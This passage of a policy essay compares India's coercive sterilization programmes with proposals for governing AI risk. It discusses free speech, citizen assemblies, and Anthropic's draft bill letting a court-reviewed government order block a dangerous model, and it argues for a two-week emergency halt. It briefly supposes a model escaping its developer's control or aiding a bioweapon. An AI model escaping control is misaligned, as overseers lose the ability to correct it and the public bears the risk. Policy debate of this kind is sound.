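Critics also need to be free to argue. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* is mostly a dialogue about whether forced sterilization discredits the ideas that inspired it. Adraste would rather people did not think about eugenics at all, because others turned Francis Galton's voluntary version into a coercive one. Beroe replies that environmentalism would then be discredited too, since Ehrlich and his supporters backed forced sterilization on a much larger scale. Beroe concludes, and Alexander says he agrees, that past atrocities should make people wary of similar acts but should rarely be a reason to restrict speech, belief or opinion, because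 a society that bans those loses its ability to correct itself.

Alexander blames Ehrlich too much for what happened in India, but his conclusion doesn't depend on that. He sees the population programmes as a reason to distrust proposals for force and surveillance, but a very poor reason to silence people who predict extinction. The same freedom of speech protects people who think the prediction is wrong, and it is also a reason against MIRI's ban on publishing research into better training methods. Such research is more like a set of instructions than an opinion, but outsiders may need some of it to check whether the danger is as great as MIRI believes.

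### A voice for the people affected

Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to discuss and approve policies against extinction, because citizens would bear the risks. They doubt that such a group would ever agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's long-term prospects. They also cite mathematical work suggesting that diverse groups solve problems better than uniform ones, though it is uncertain how well that applies to such unusual questions.

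Democracy was a limited safeguard in India. Elected governments set sterilization targets for years before the Emergency, and after 1977 they shifted the burden from men to women without being voted out for it. Voting protects people best when those a measure would harm can block it or at least change it. For MIRI's treaty, those people would include AI researchers and people in countries that had not signed. But doing nothing also imposes a risk on people who have no say, because if superintelligence could kill everyone, the companies trying to build it are risking billions of lives.

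### When delay could be fatal

Fertility changes over decades, so a year's delay for hearings in 1976 would have made little difference to India's population. There might be much less time to act on AI. If a model was about to escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon, it might do so before a court had finished reading the evidence.

Anthropic's draft bill shows how hard it is to balance speed against protection from abuse. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. According to Hashim, the judge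 would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. He promised to rewrite a different part of the bill, the one that would override some state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the government should take a dangerous model down before arguing about it, because some mistakes with AI would be permanent.

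Mowshowitz is right about the order. The bill demands almost as much as the Siracusa Principles do for suspending basic rights, although blocking a model mostly costs money and time. Suppose a two-week delay costs $1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of the catastrophe is above

$1 billion / $1 trillion = 0.1%

Anthropic's fear of abuse is also reasonable, as its dispute with the Pentagon shows. Congress could meet both concerns by letting the Commerce Department block a model for two weeks on its own authority. The order would then lapse unless a court extended it, and the department should not be able to renew it on the same evidence.

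Governments can do much of the slow work in advance. Under the Siracusa Principles, they should write their procedures for declaring an emergency before one happens. Bostrom's standby surveillance is a riskier kind of preparation because it sets up the surveillance system as well as the rules. Nielsen accepts that safety often depends on surveillance, but he wants technical limits on what the watchers can do, so that people don't have to trust them. One example is screening orders for synthetic DNA while they remain encrypted. He admits that nobody yet knows how to do this for surveillance in general. Until someone does, a government that builds such a system has to trust whoever controls it next. Sanjay Gandhi, for example, was able to use sterilisation camps and quotas that India already had.
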